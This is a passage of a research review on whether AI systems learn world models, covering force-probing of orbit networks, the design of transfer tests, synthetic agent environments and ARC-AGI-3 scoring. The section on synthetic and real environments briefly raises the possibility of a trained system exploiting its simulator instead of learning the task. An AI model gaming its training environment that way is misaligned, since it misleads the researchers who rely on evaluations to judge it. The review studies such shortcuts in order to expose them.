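| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The force was evidently much easier to read from the unchanged network than from the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the deeper layers, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data caused this. Every example came from our solar system, where the star's mass is always 1, so the network could fit the labels with shortcuts that fail for other stars.

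This is a plausible account of the second of the three original tests, but not of the third, in which Vafa, Chang and their co-authors fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force using 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The linear probe's advantage in the table may also come partly from more varied training data. In their experiments on fluids, Internò and colleagues trained the probes on examples from the broad original training set. If they did the same for orbits, the probe had more varied data than the fine-tuned network.

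A correlation of 0.91 doesn't amount to Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave $1/r^2$ plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply $1/r^2$. Internò and colleagues call the formula an approximation. For orbits, they also didn't compare against an untrained network, which would be a more demanding baseline than raw positions because, like the trained network, it transforms the positions nonlinearly.

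### Changing the training and repeating the test

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closest to testing whether a better training set-up would let a network pass. They trained transformers of about the original size on 100,000 single-planet systems, a hundredth of the original number. All the networks learned to predict the next position, but their set-ups differed. Some also had to predict a physical quantity. Others used positions relative to the star, a "temporal" objective that rewards predicting how the network's internal representation of a planet will change, or a built-in module that compares pairs of bodies. They then fine-tuned each network on 25 force vectors per orbit, for orbits modeled on the eight planets.

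In the table, a force-direction score of 1 means every predicted force points the right way, and 0 means no overall agreement. The forecast errors are averages over three training runs, but each force score comes from a single run.

| Training | Forecast error (squared distance) | Force-direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Next position only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| With angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| With force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
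| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions, temporal objective | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise module | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The training set-up clearly makes a difference, since relative positions and the temporal objective together raised the score from 0.34 to 0.54. The improvement persisted when Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, with scores of 0.27 and 0.41. But even the best network was far from reliable at pointing towards the star. Better prediction of orbits also did not bring better transfer to forces, since the most accurate forecaster had the lowest force score in the table.

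The row for force is the most useful for judging the test itself. A transfer test needs a positive control, which is a network that certainly encodes the quantity and so should pass. The networks trained to predict force come close to meeting that requirement, but the one that was tested scored lower than the network that had never been trained on forces. If the tested force network did encode force, then this kind of fine-tuning can fail to detect a quantity that a network encodes.

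The control is imperfect, though. On one orbit that Christou and colleagues examined closely, the force-trained networks' predictions were no better than a fixed arrow. The stars in these tests were also about a hundred times heavier than any in the training data. This shouldn't affect the direction of the force, but it makes the planets move much faster than those in the training data.

Christou and colleagues also tried linear readouts without retraining, and these almost completely failed. For four versions of the network, the readouts of acceleration had a normalized error of about 0.99, where 1 means that they explain nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues report. The smaller training set or the different coordinates used for these four versions may explain the discrepancy. Until someone runs both methods on the same network, we won't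 know how generally orbit prediction makes force readable.

The original failure therefore establishes something fairly narrow, though it matters in practice. Someone who fine-tuned that network in the usual way on a few force labels would get inaccurate force predictions. Concluding that the network had no model of the dynamics would also require showing that the same procedure succeeds on a network that has one, and that the original network hadn't simply recorded the motion in another form, such as an ellipse.

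### Language models and unexplained numbers

Vafa, Chang and their co-authors also gave a version of the test to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of them. They had to fill in the strength at the other positions. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes". Most of the answers were poor.

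The task in the sample prompt needs little calculation once one thinks of the right law. At position (−26.06, −7.01) the outcome is 0.00002908, and at (−26.04, −7.08) it is 0.00002909. Multiplying each by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance gives the outcome in every other row, including the last, at (−20.28, −15.66), where it is about 0.0000323.

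All three models were trained on a great deal of physics and could state Newton's law on request. Their failure therefore shows that they didn't apply the law to numbers nobody had identified as forces, not that they lacked it. This is the clearest case in the dispute of a system failing to transfer something it has.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) is a newer test in which a language model runs experiments in a simulated world and then explicitly states the law that governs it. In one run, limited to 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 studied a two-dimensional world with gravity. It proposed that the pull is inversely proportional to distance, rather than to the square of distance as in the familiar law, and worked out which property of the objects produced the pull and which resisted it. The model chose its own experiments and knew that it was looking for a law, so the result doesn't show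 whether it would recognize one in a table of unexplained numbers.

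## What success on held-out synthetic environments shows

Success in a transfer test can mislead as easily as failure. Suppose a robot gets out of mazes by keeping its left hand on the wall. This works in any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, so the robot can leave thousands of mazes it has never seen without a map. What its success shows depends on what was new about those mazes and how well a robot without a map would do in them.

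### What is new in the test

Researchers use the word "unseen" for very different tests. The table lists six kinds of novelty, roughly in order of how much a success on each rules out.

| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What may still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | New sounds in the original tiger problem | Memory of particular episodes | A rule that suits only the training settings, such as waiting for a lead of two |
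| Parameter value | Hearing that is correct 70% of the time, after training at 65%, 75% and 85% | A rule tuned to one setting | A table of leads with the gaps filled in |
| Combination | Poor hearing and a tiger that switches doors, after training on each alone | A separate habit for each game | Habits that happen to work together |
| Rule | A tiger that switches doors, after training only on tigers that stay put | A state that is enough only under the old rules, like the tiger counter | A cautious policy that does well under both rules |
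| Family | Mazes from a different program | Quirks of one generator | Features that all the generators share |
| Real environment | An actual building | Quirks of artificial environments | Earlier experience of that environment |

In every case, the agent also needs a way to find out about the change. Nobody could choose the right lead for 70% hearing without knowing that figure or being able to measure it.

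Whether a change counts as a new value or a new rule depends on the agent's training. A tiger that switches doors with probability 0.1 follows a new rule for an agent trained only on stationary tigers, but 0.1 is only a new value for an agent trained on switching probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2. Tests lower in the table are not always harder, since a real corridor can be simpler than an artificial maze.

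A new family of environments can also share structure with the training families. Kruskal's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and depth-first search generate mazes in quite different ways, but in their usual form they all produce mazes without loops. The walls in these mazes are all connected, so a wall-following robot trained on two of the generators would pass a test on the third. It could still fail in a maze with a free-standing block of walls, because it might circle the block forever.

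### How much one success counts

A success favors a general model over a shortcut only if it was more probable under the general model. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation, with $G$ for the general model and $S$ for the shortcut:

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{success})}{P(S \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid G)}{P(\text{success} \mid S)}$$

Suppose a system with a general model would pass either of two tests with probability 0.95, while a system using a shortcut would pass the easy test with probability 0.60 and the hard test with probability 0.05. Passing the easy test would multiply the odds in favor of the general model by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Passing the hard test would multiply them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the shortcut is the only alternative, someone who started out 20% confident in the general model would be 28% confident after a pass on the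 easy test, or 83% confident after a pass on the hard one. Failing the easy test would be more informative than passing it, because it would divide the odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

A good environment can still make a poor test if researchers measure the wrong thing. In the tiger problem with 70% hearing accuracy, an agent that recalculates its threshold waits for a lead of four and then finds the safe door 96.7% of the time. An agent that still uses the old lead of two finds it 84.5% of the time. Finding the safe door in one round therefore multiplies the odds that the agent has recalculated by only about 1.15. Researchers can tell the two agents apart almost at once by checking whether the agent listens again at a lead of two.

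The best way to find the shortcut's chance of success is to build the shortcut and run it on the test. Garg's Othello baseline did this for probes by recording who placed each disc but ignoring flips. A wall-following robot would do it for mazes. Without such a baseline, a reader can't tell whether a system's 95% score on unseen environments raises the odds 19-fold or hardly at all.

### How many environments a test contains

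Several successes multiply the odds repeatedly only if each one tests the shortcut independently. At about 1.6 per success, 20 independent successes would multiply the odds by roughly 10,000. But suppose that a shortcut works either in a whole family of environments or in none of it, as wall-following works in all mazes without loops. A thousand successes in one family are then as probable under the shortcut as one success, so the odds still rise only 1.6-fold.

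One can also put an upper limit on the failure rate without assuming a particular shortcut. If a system fails in a proportion $f$ of families, the chance that it passes in all $n$ independently drawn families is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $f$ gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

| Families tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
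|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the thousand instances all came from one randomly chosen family, they would limit the failure rate within that family to 0.3%, but the limit on the failure rate for other families would still be 95%.

The limit of 14% after 20 families applies only to families from the same source, and it assumes that the draws were independent. If the 20 families are variations on four templates, and the system succeeds on either all or none of a template's families, the 20 successes count as four and the limit rises to 53%.

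### Why new environments require more than new goals

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model specifies how variables influence one another, and so what happens when someone changes one of them from outside.

In their set-up, an agent sees some of the environment's variables and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and on environment variables that the decision does not affect. Before the agent decides, someone may change the environment through "local interventions", which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables. For example, an intervention might force a lamp on or move an object two steps to the left. The change may also be a mixture, in which each of several interventions occurs with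 some probability. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.

If the agent decides optimally under every such mixture, then for almost every environment of this kind, its decisions determine how all the variables that affect the payoff influence one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak influences may go undetected. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for any change and any payoff.

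Two variables are enough to show why the direction of causation matters. Suppose a corridor in the office has a door that is locked half the time and a red lamp that matches the lock (on when locked, off when unlocked) 90% of the time. The lock might control the lamp, as in a warning light, or the lamp's circuit might control the lock. Each combination of lamp and lock is as common in one version as in the other, so a robot that only watches can't tell them apart. Trying the door is worth 10 if it is unlocked and nothing if it is locked, while a detour is always worth 3.

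| Situation | If the lock controls the lamp | If the lamp controls the lock |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on by itself | Unlocked 10% of the time: take the detour | Unlocked 10% of the time: take the detour |
| Someone has switched the lamp on by hand | Unlocked 50% of the time: try the door | Unlocked 10% of the time: take the detour |

A robot that chooses correctly in the second row must have the direction right. An observer can also use its choices to recover the probability that the door is unlocked, much as the robot's green and red lights revealed how often a door opens. The observer tells the robot that someone has switched the lamp on and that, with probability $q$, someone has also locked the door by hand. If the lock controls the lamp, trying the door is worth $10(1-q)(0.5)$, so the detour becomes the better choice when $q$ passes 0.4. From that value the observer can calculate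 the original chance of an unlocked door as $0.3/(1-0.4)$, or 0.5. Richens and Everitt's proof also involves finding mixtures at which the best decision changes.

New goals need not reveal the direction of influence between two variables. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change in the same time step. An agent can plan optimally for any goal if it knows the probability of each combination of their values after each action, and those probabilities almost always fit either direction of influence. So the robot could learn to wait until the lamp is off and the door is unlocked, or pursue any other goal about the two, without knowing which controls the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

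Richens and Everitt's theorem also applies when the agent can see only some of the variables. How the hidden variables influence one another can still be inferred from the agent's decisions, provided that the agent also copes with changes to those variables. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment with uncertain effects on their underlying diseases. To make good decisions without experimenting first, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

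The theorem supports weaker conclusions about entirely new environments. An intervention changes variables the environment already has, but a new family of environments usually adds new ones, and Richens and Everitt say that a change in the set of variables does not naturally count as an intervention. Their result therefore applies to new values, new combinations and some new rules. It also doesn't cover agents whose actions change the environment, although they expect it can be extended to such agents. No finite test can include every mixture of changes, so success on a few mixtures is evidence for only part of a causal model.

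The theorem also implies that training data limit what a system can achieve. A robot that had only watched the lamp and the lock would need other data, or the right starting assumption, to choose reliably after someone switched the lamp on by hand. For language models, the other data are usually the text from their original training.

### New rooms and new combinations

Many tests on unseen environments change only the instance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to imitate ALFWorld, a program that simulates a household in text. An agent types a command such as "open drawer 2", and ALFWorld describes the result. After training on 40,000 recorded episodes, the models gave replies that exactly matched ALFWorld's more than 99% of the time.

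Seven other language models then attempted household tasks inside each learned simulator, and the researchers replayed the models' actions in ALFWorld. The table shows the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the models' success rate when working directly in ALFWorld.

| Learned simulator | Main test | New layouts of familiar rooms | New room types or layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
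| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulators learned transferable dynamics rather than just memorizing layouts. The scores support this, but the test is easier than it sounds because the simulator receives a full description of the house before each episode. The description includes the contents of each closed cupboard and even the text that should appear when the agent opens it. The house is therefore hidden from the agent but not from the simulator, which only has to apply familiar rules to a new list of objects.

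The simulators did worse when they lacked this information. In WebShop, an artificial online shop, they could not predict what a search would return, and the ratios were 0.67 and 0.76. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator had apparently learned how the shop works but could not infer what it stocked.

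An unfamiliar agent can be as hard for a learned model to handle as an unfamiliar room. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes had a ratio of only 0.49 when the weaker GPT-4o-mini used it. Replacing three quarters of those episodes with ones from three other models raised the ratio to 0.81. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks that were trained on shortest routes failed after random detours. A test that varies the layout but keeps the same sensible agent would miss this problem.

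In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks across several simulated services, such as booking a flight and then reserving a restaurant that suits the arrival time. They then tested the models on combinations of services that had each appeared in training, but never together. The table shows the improvement over the same models before training, in percentage points.

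| Model size (parameters) | Whole task, familiar combinations | Whole task, new combinations | Correct final records, familiar combinations | Correct final records, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +6.7 | +5.3 | +37.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | +30.0 | +24.0 | +48.5 | +26.9 |
| 8 billion | +28.0 | +16.0 | +30.4 | +14.6 |

Between 57% and 80% of the improvement on whole tasks carried over to new combinations, so the models had not simply memorized complete workflows. But some of what they learned must have been tied to particular combinations, unless the new ones were harder to improve on for some other reason. A smaller share of the improvement on records in the services' databases carried over, and for the smallest model none of it did.

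It is also unclear whether the models learned how the services work or acquired better habits for using them. On outside benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly reused the results of earlier steps 11.7% of the time, up from 6.7% before training. But an agent can learn to copy an arrival time from a travel service into a restaurant booking without being able to predict how either service would respond to an unusual request. Yu, Lan and colleagues say that their results do not establish reliable performance in entirely new services.

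### Learning about web search from a terminal

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a more surprising kind of transfer. The team took a 35-billion-parameter language model with no special training as a simulator and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict what a computer terminal would display after each command. They then tested its predictions in three domains outside this training: software engineering, web search and calls to outside tools. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

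The last column of the table gives the main benchmark scores of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released model of the same size that also had no simulator training.

| Domain | Before training | After training on terminal data | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 47.6 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |

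The gains appeared within the first ten training steps and then held steady. The Qwen team suggests that training reinforced general knowledge about how environments respond to actions, how errors spread and how changes build up over several turns.

The speed of the gains could also mean that the training elicited knowledge the model already had. Terminal data contains very little information about what a search engine returns, so the model could hardly have learned this from ten training steps on it. But its original training would have included a lot of text about websites, software and tools. The new training may mainly have taught it to answer as an environment would, in the right format and without commentary.

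Results from Li, Wang and colleagues make this explanation more plausible. When they put three example episodes in the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy at predicting ALFWorld's replies rose from 35% to 67% without any training. A model can learn what sort of answer to give from three episodes, but not much about households.

The released model's scores support elicitation more in some domains than in others. If they are comparable with those from the terminal experiment, training raised the model only to about the level of its untrained relative on terminals and tool calls. In software engineering and web search, it went well beyond that level. Separate results for format and factual accuracy would help explain the difference, as would a control that rewarded the model only for using the right format.

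On either account, the model must have knowledge that it can use in several domains. On the elicitation account, though, practice on terminals did not produce this knowledge. The three other domains were new only relative to the last stage of training, so success there is little evidence of how the model would perform in an environment that its original training data did not describe.

### From synthetic environments to real ones

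Success in a real environment, unlike success in a synthetic one, rules out the possibility that a system has learned to exploit the simulator. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Fara-1.5* (2026) with agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots and clicking. They built working replicas of four websites (Allrecipes, Apple, HuggingFace and GitHub) and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at tasks in the replicas. They then tested it on the live sites, along with a control model that was trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated domains.

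The control succeeded on 73.4% of the live tasks and the model that had also trained on replicas succeeded on 83.4%. The improvement ranged from 5 points on Allrecipes to 13.5 on HuggingFace. Training on replicas therefore helped the model on the real sites, despite their advertisements, delays and different layouts.

However, the replicas were copies of the test sites, so the model had practiced for those sites and was not tested on a new family of environments. The control also had less training data, so some of the 10 points may come from extra practice with websites in general. Training a control on the same amount of data from replicas of four other sites would show how much. The control already succeeded on nearly three quarters of the tasks, so most of the ability to use these sites did not come from the replicas.

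Awadallah and colleagues also report a test in the opposite direction, from the open web to synthetic environments. Fara-7B, an earlier model trained only on the open web, succeeded on 73.5% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. It succeeded on only 18.8% of tasks in six synthetic environments, including an email program and a calendar. They take this to confirm that generalizing from the open web to services that require a login is hard.

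But the developers had trained Fara-7B to stop before irreversible actions such as submitting a form, and the synthetic environments were built partly to test such actions. Some of its failures may therefore come from following that training rather than from a poor model of the environment, just as a network may fail to predict forces for reasons other than not having learned the law of gravity. Its successor, Fara1.5-9B, scored 71.8% on new tasks in the same six environments after training in them, but those tasks were of familiar types.

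The Qwen team went further and had a language model simulate the environment too. The simulator invented worlds for a search agent, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars, and produced search results to match. Training only in these worlds raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting facts from the real web, from 34.0 to 50.3. A version trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the first 60 steps of training.

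This is good evidence that skills learned in an invented world can work in the real one, at least for search, but weaker evidence that the agent acquired a model of the web. The team had instructed the simulator to keep complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open pages to find them. The number of times it opened pages rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, while the number for the agent with the live search engine fell to 1.5. On a benchmark that rewards complete tables of facts, a habit of opening more pages could explain much of the advantage.

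### How the makers of a test influence its result

In the search experiment, the designers chose a training environment to correct a particular weakness. Choosing environments is sensible in training, but it can weaken a test. Designers who choose the held-out environments can favor, even unintentionally, those that resemble the training environments or suit their method. They can also stop adding environments once the results look good. The calculation that 20 successes leave a failure rate of at most 14% assumes that the designers did neither.

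One remedy is to choose environments at random from a list published in advance. Awadallah and colleagues came close to this by choosing their four sites at random from those in WebVoyager. Their result is therefore some evidence about the other sites in that benchmark, though four sites are too few to show much. It would be better still if someone who had no part in the training wrote the test generators.

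Environments from a single pipeline can also share unintended features. Awadallah and colleagues had a coding agent build all their synthetic websites with the same software and kind of database. CrossEnv's pipeline keeps a task only if an agent completes it in at least two of five attempts, which removes tasks that current agents find too hard or too strange. A system could rely on such regularities, for instance by assuming that every task has a solution and that nothing changes unless the agent acts. Testing the system on new environments from the same pipeline would not reveal this reliance.

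Researchers have few established ways to measure how much synthetic environments differ from one another. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that good methods exist for checking that an environment works correctly, but that methods for evaluating diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world are under-researched. Until these methods improve, the number of environments in a test will be a poor guide to how many independent chances the test had to expose a shortcut.

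Overlap with pre-training is harder to remove. The Qwen team's invented worlds remove part of it, because an agent can't remember facts about a fictional migration to Mars. But those worlds still have search engines, web pages and links that work in the usual way, and a language model has read a lot about these. Testing whether it can cope with new rules as well as new facts requires worlds whose rules are also invented.

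## Tests in which a system must learn an unfamiliar world

To test how well a system copes with new environments, researchers put it in a world whose rules it doesn't know, let it explore, and give it a task that depends on those rules. This excludes more shortcuts than changing only the layout. Systems have improved quickly at these tests. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026, and by November several scored above 97%, although part of the rise comes from a change in how the test handles memory.

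### The case for novel games

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, argue that most tests examine the wrong thing. They measure a model that a system built during long training, whereas people constantly build new ones from little experience. Ying and colleagues separate two levels of model. An instance world model $\Omega_1$ describes one environment, like a mental map of New York City. An abstract world model $\Omega_2$ holds principles that apply in many environments, like the everyday physics that someone takes along when they move to another city. With two levels, learning from observations $o$ follows Bayes' rule:

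$$P(\Omega_1,\Omega_2 \mid o) \propto P(o \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)\,P(\Omega_2)$$

The middle term explains why people learn quickly. Someone who assumes that solid objects block each other has excluded most possible rules for a new game before making a move.

Ying and colleagues propose testing systems on "novel games", in which the aim, the rules or the properties of objects are unknown at the start or change during play. New levels of a familiar game don't qualify. The games should differ enough from well-known ones that online guides don't help, and average people should find them intuitive. They should also require different kinds of model, including models of what other players want. Because a game stops being novel once systems have practiced it, Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps producing new ones.

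These tests do not show whether fast adaptation requires a world model. A large network might adapt by matching patterns it learned from very varied training, much as Brooks's robots worked without internal models. Success in a novel game is therefore direct evidence of fast adaptation but only indirect evidence of a world model.

### Exploring first and answering later

A more direct approach is to ask about the world after the exploration has ended. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, call their version of this procedure WorldTest. A system explores a world without any rewards, resets it whenever it likes, and decides when to stop. It then enters an altered version of that world with an explicit goal. AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 cells by 16, with three tasks for each:

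- **Hidden frames.** The system watches a recording with parts of the picture covered, and picks which of six options belongs in the covered part of the last frame.
- **Planning.** It must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.
- **Change detection.** It plays a version in which one rule changes partway through, and must name the step at which the change first shows.

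Change detection is the most unusual of these. The right answer is the first step at which the picture would have been impossible under the old rules, so a system must have learned what those rules forbid as well as what usually happens.

Warrier and colleagues gave the 129 tasks to 517 people and five language models. The people scored 90.2%, and the best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model tested later, scored 39.9%.

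These figures do not compare people and models on the same terms. For each task, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th-percentile score from 20 human attempts, because some participants made little effort. If only five of the 20 people solve a planning task, the human score is still full marks. Each model had one attempt. A fair comparison would use the average human score, or the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by the model.

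The models' scores should also be compared with a baseline. Warrier and colleagues ran an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps, and it triggered the rule change in 80% of runs on average. Their scoring formula gives at least about 0.2 to any answer after the change, however late, so a random agent that named the last frame after 1,000 steps would score at least 16%.

| Task | Random play | Claude Opus 4.6 |
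|---|---|---|
| Hidden frames | 16.7% | 44.2% |
| Planning | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Change detection | At least 16% | 19.8% |

Opus 4.6 evidently learned something that helped with hidden frames, and probably with planning. Its change-detection score is almost no evidence that it learned any rules.

A low score doesn't show that a system failed to learn a world's dynamics. Warrier and colleagues built another agent that had the true program for every world, and it still scored below the composite person on all three tasks. It used that knowledge poorly, since it looked for rule changes by acting at random and searched at most ten steps ahead when planning.

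People also explored differently from the models. About an eighth of their distinct actions were resets, and another eighth were pauses to see what the world did by itself. Resets and pauses together made up less than 7% of distinct actions for each of the original five models. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which suggests that they were rerunning an experiment. Yet the models saw most of the rules at work while exploring. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of them and o3 triggered 78.4%, compared with 92.5% for people, so missing experience probably explains only part of the gap. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. They sometimes noticed that a recording contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still answered by the old rule.

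In principle, a system should be able to do all three tasks after exploring once, and doing so would be good evidence that its model is task-general. But AutumnBench gives each task its own exploration phase, and the system knows in advance which type of task will follow, though not which frames will be hidden or which rule will change. A system that expects a planning task can therefore concentrate on what it can control and ignore the rest. A stricter test would let the system explore once and then set all three tasks without warning.

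### ARC-AGI-3 and the price of an action

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games, 25 of them public, in which a system must work out both the controls and the goal without instructions. Each turn, the system sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Later levels combine what the system learned in earlier ones. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so a system can't succeed by memorizing the public games' rules.

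A system that takes $a$ actions to complete a level for which people needed $h$ earns a score of $(h/a)^2$, capped slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

Squaring has a large effect. A system that finishes the first three of five levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores 25%. The second system must have worked out more of the game, so the score measures how quickly a system learns rather than how much it eventually learns.

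The human baseline is also selective. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person could solve them all. The figure for $h$ is roughly the median among those who completed the level, which excludes everyone who gave up.

### How much of the score is memory

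A model plays the games through a harness, the software that passes it each frame and returns its action to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the same private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

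| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games and the model are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model can remember and reuse. A score of 62.7% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6 Astra could not infer the rules of the remaining games.

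The same issue had come up in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then published its own result in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rejects that comparison because the two scores come from different harnesses. The increase in the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still large.

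By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, so these scores probably come from the Provider Adapter or something like it.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, since people remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's measure, the model learned these games more efficiently than people.

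That measure counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether efficient play requires a model

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that action counts show how efficiently a system behaves but do not establish its underlying ability to adapt. Two players can take the same number of actions after forming quite different ideas of the game.

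The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote are more informative. They record where objects are, what each control does and which moves to make in what order, in a shorthand the model invented for the game. In a separate set-up where it could run code, the model wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. A program that predicts the effect of a move is a transition model that anyone can query, so this is the clearest sign of a world model in any of these tests. But that world model belongs to GPT-6 Astra and its tools together, and the 99.9% came from a different set-up.

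The notes might also be a by-product with little effect on play. Researchers settled a similar doubt about Othello-GPT by editing its encoded board and checking whether its moves changed. ARC Prize reports no such test of the notes, but one could swap two controls in them and check whether the next moves were wrong.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's earlier versions, which used static puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' numerical color code, although nobody had given it the code. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a developer could generate many lookalike games and train a model on them. This would teach the model what kinds of rules to expect in a private game, though not the game's actual rules. In Ying and colleagues' terms, the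 model would have acquired an abstract world model of this studio's games, which may be narrower than an ability to learn any unfamiliar world.

### How many examples a rule takes

A game score depends on how well a system explores, remembers, guesses the goal and predicts what an action will do. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured prediction separately in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* They identified 69 mechanics in 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A mechanic is a rule such as "this tile rotates whatever lands on it", and they counted one exposure each time the rule took effect. Their world model, WARC, is a small network that first trains on recordings of other games. As a person plays an unfamiliar game, WARC predicts each frame, then adjusts its weights based on the actual frame.

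The researchers scored only the cells that a mechanic changes, because a program that copies the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right. They counted a mechanic as learned once WARC's accuracy reached 80% and stayed there. WARC learned about four in five mechanics, half of them within about 80 exposures. Without updates during play, it learned only one in seven. DreamerV3, which also updated its weights, learned 9%.

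To find out whether WARC had merely memorized what it saw, Onoda and colleagues stopped updating it and tested it on other recordings of the same game. After 10 to 19 exposures, it was about 80% accurate for key presses in places where it had never seen that key used, and about 70% accurate for unfamiliar clicks. For clicks in the next level, accuracy was only about 40%. WARC also overgeneralized. Once it had learned that a key moves an object, it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall it met.

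Eighty exposures is a lot by human standards. In one public game, people finish one level in about 50 actions and another in fewer than five, so they must learn at least some rules from a handful of examples. GPT-6 Astra must too, since it usually needs even fewer actions. WARC has much less prior experience, having trained on only 16 or 17 other games. Onoda and colleagues found that adding more games to this training helped more than adding recordings of the same games. This fits Ying and colleagues' account, in which experience of many worlds provides the assumptions that make the next one easy to learn.

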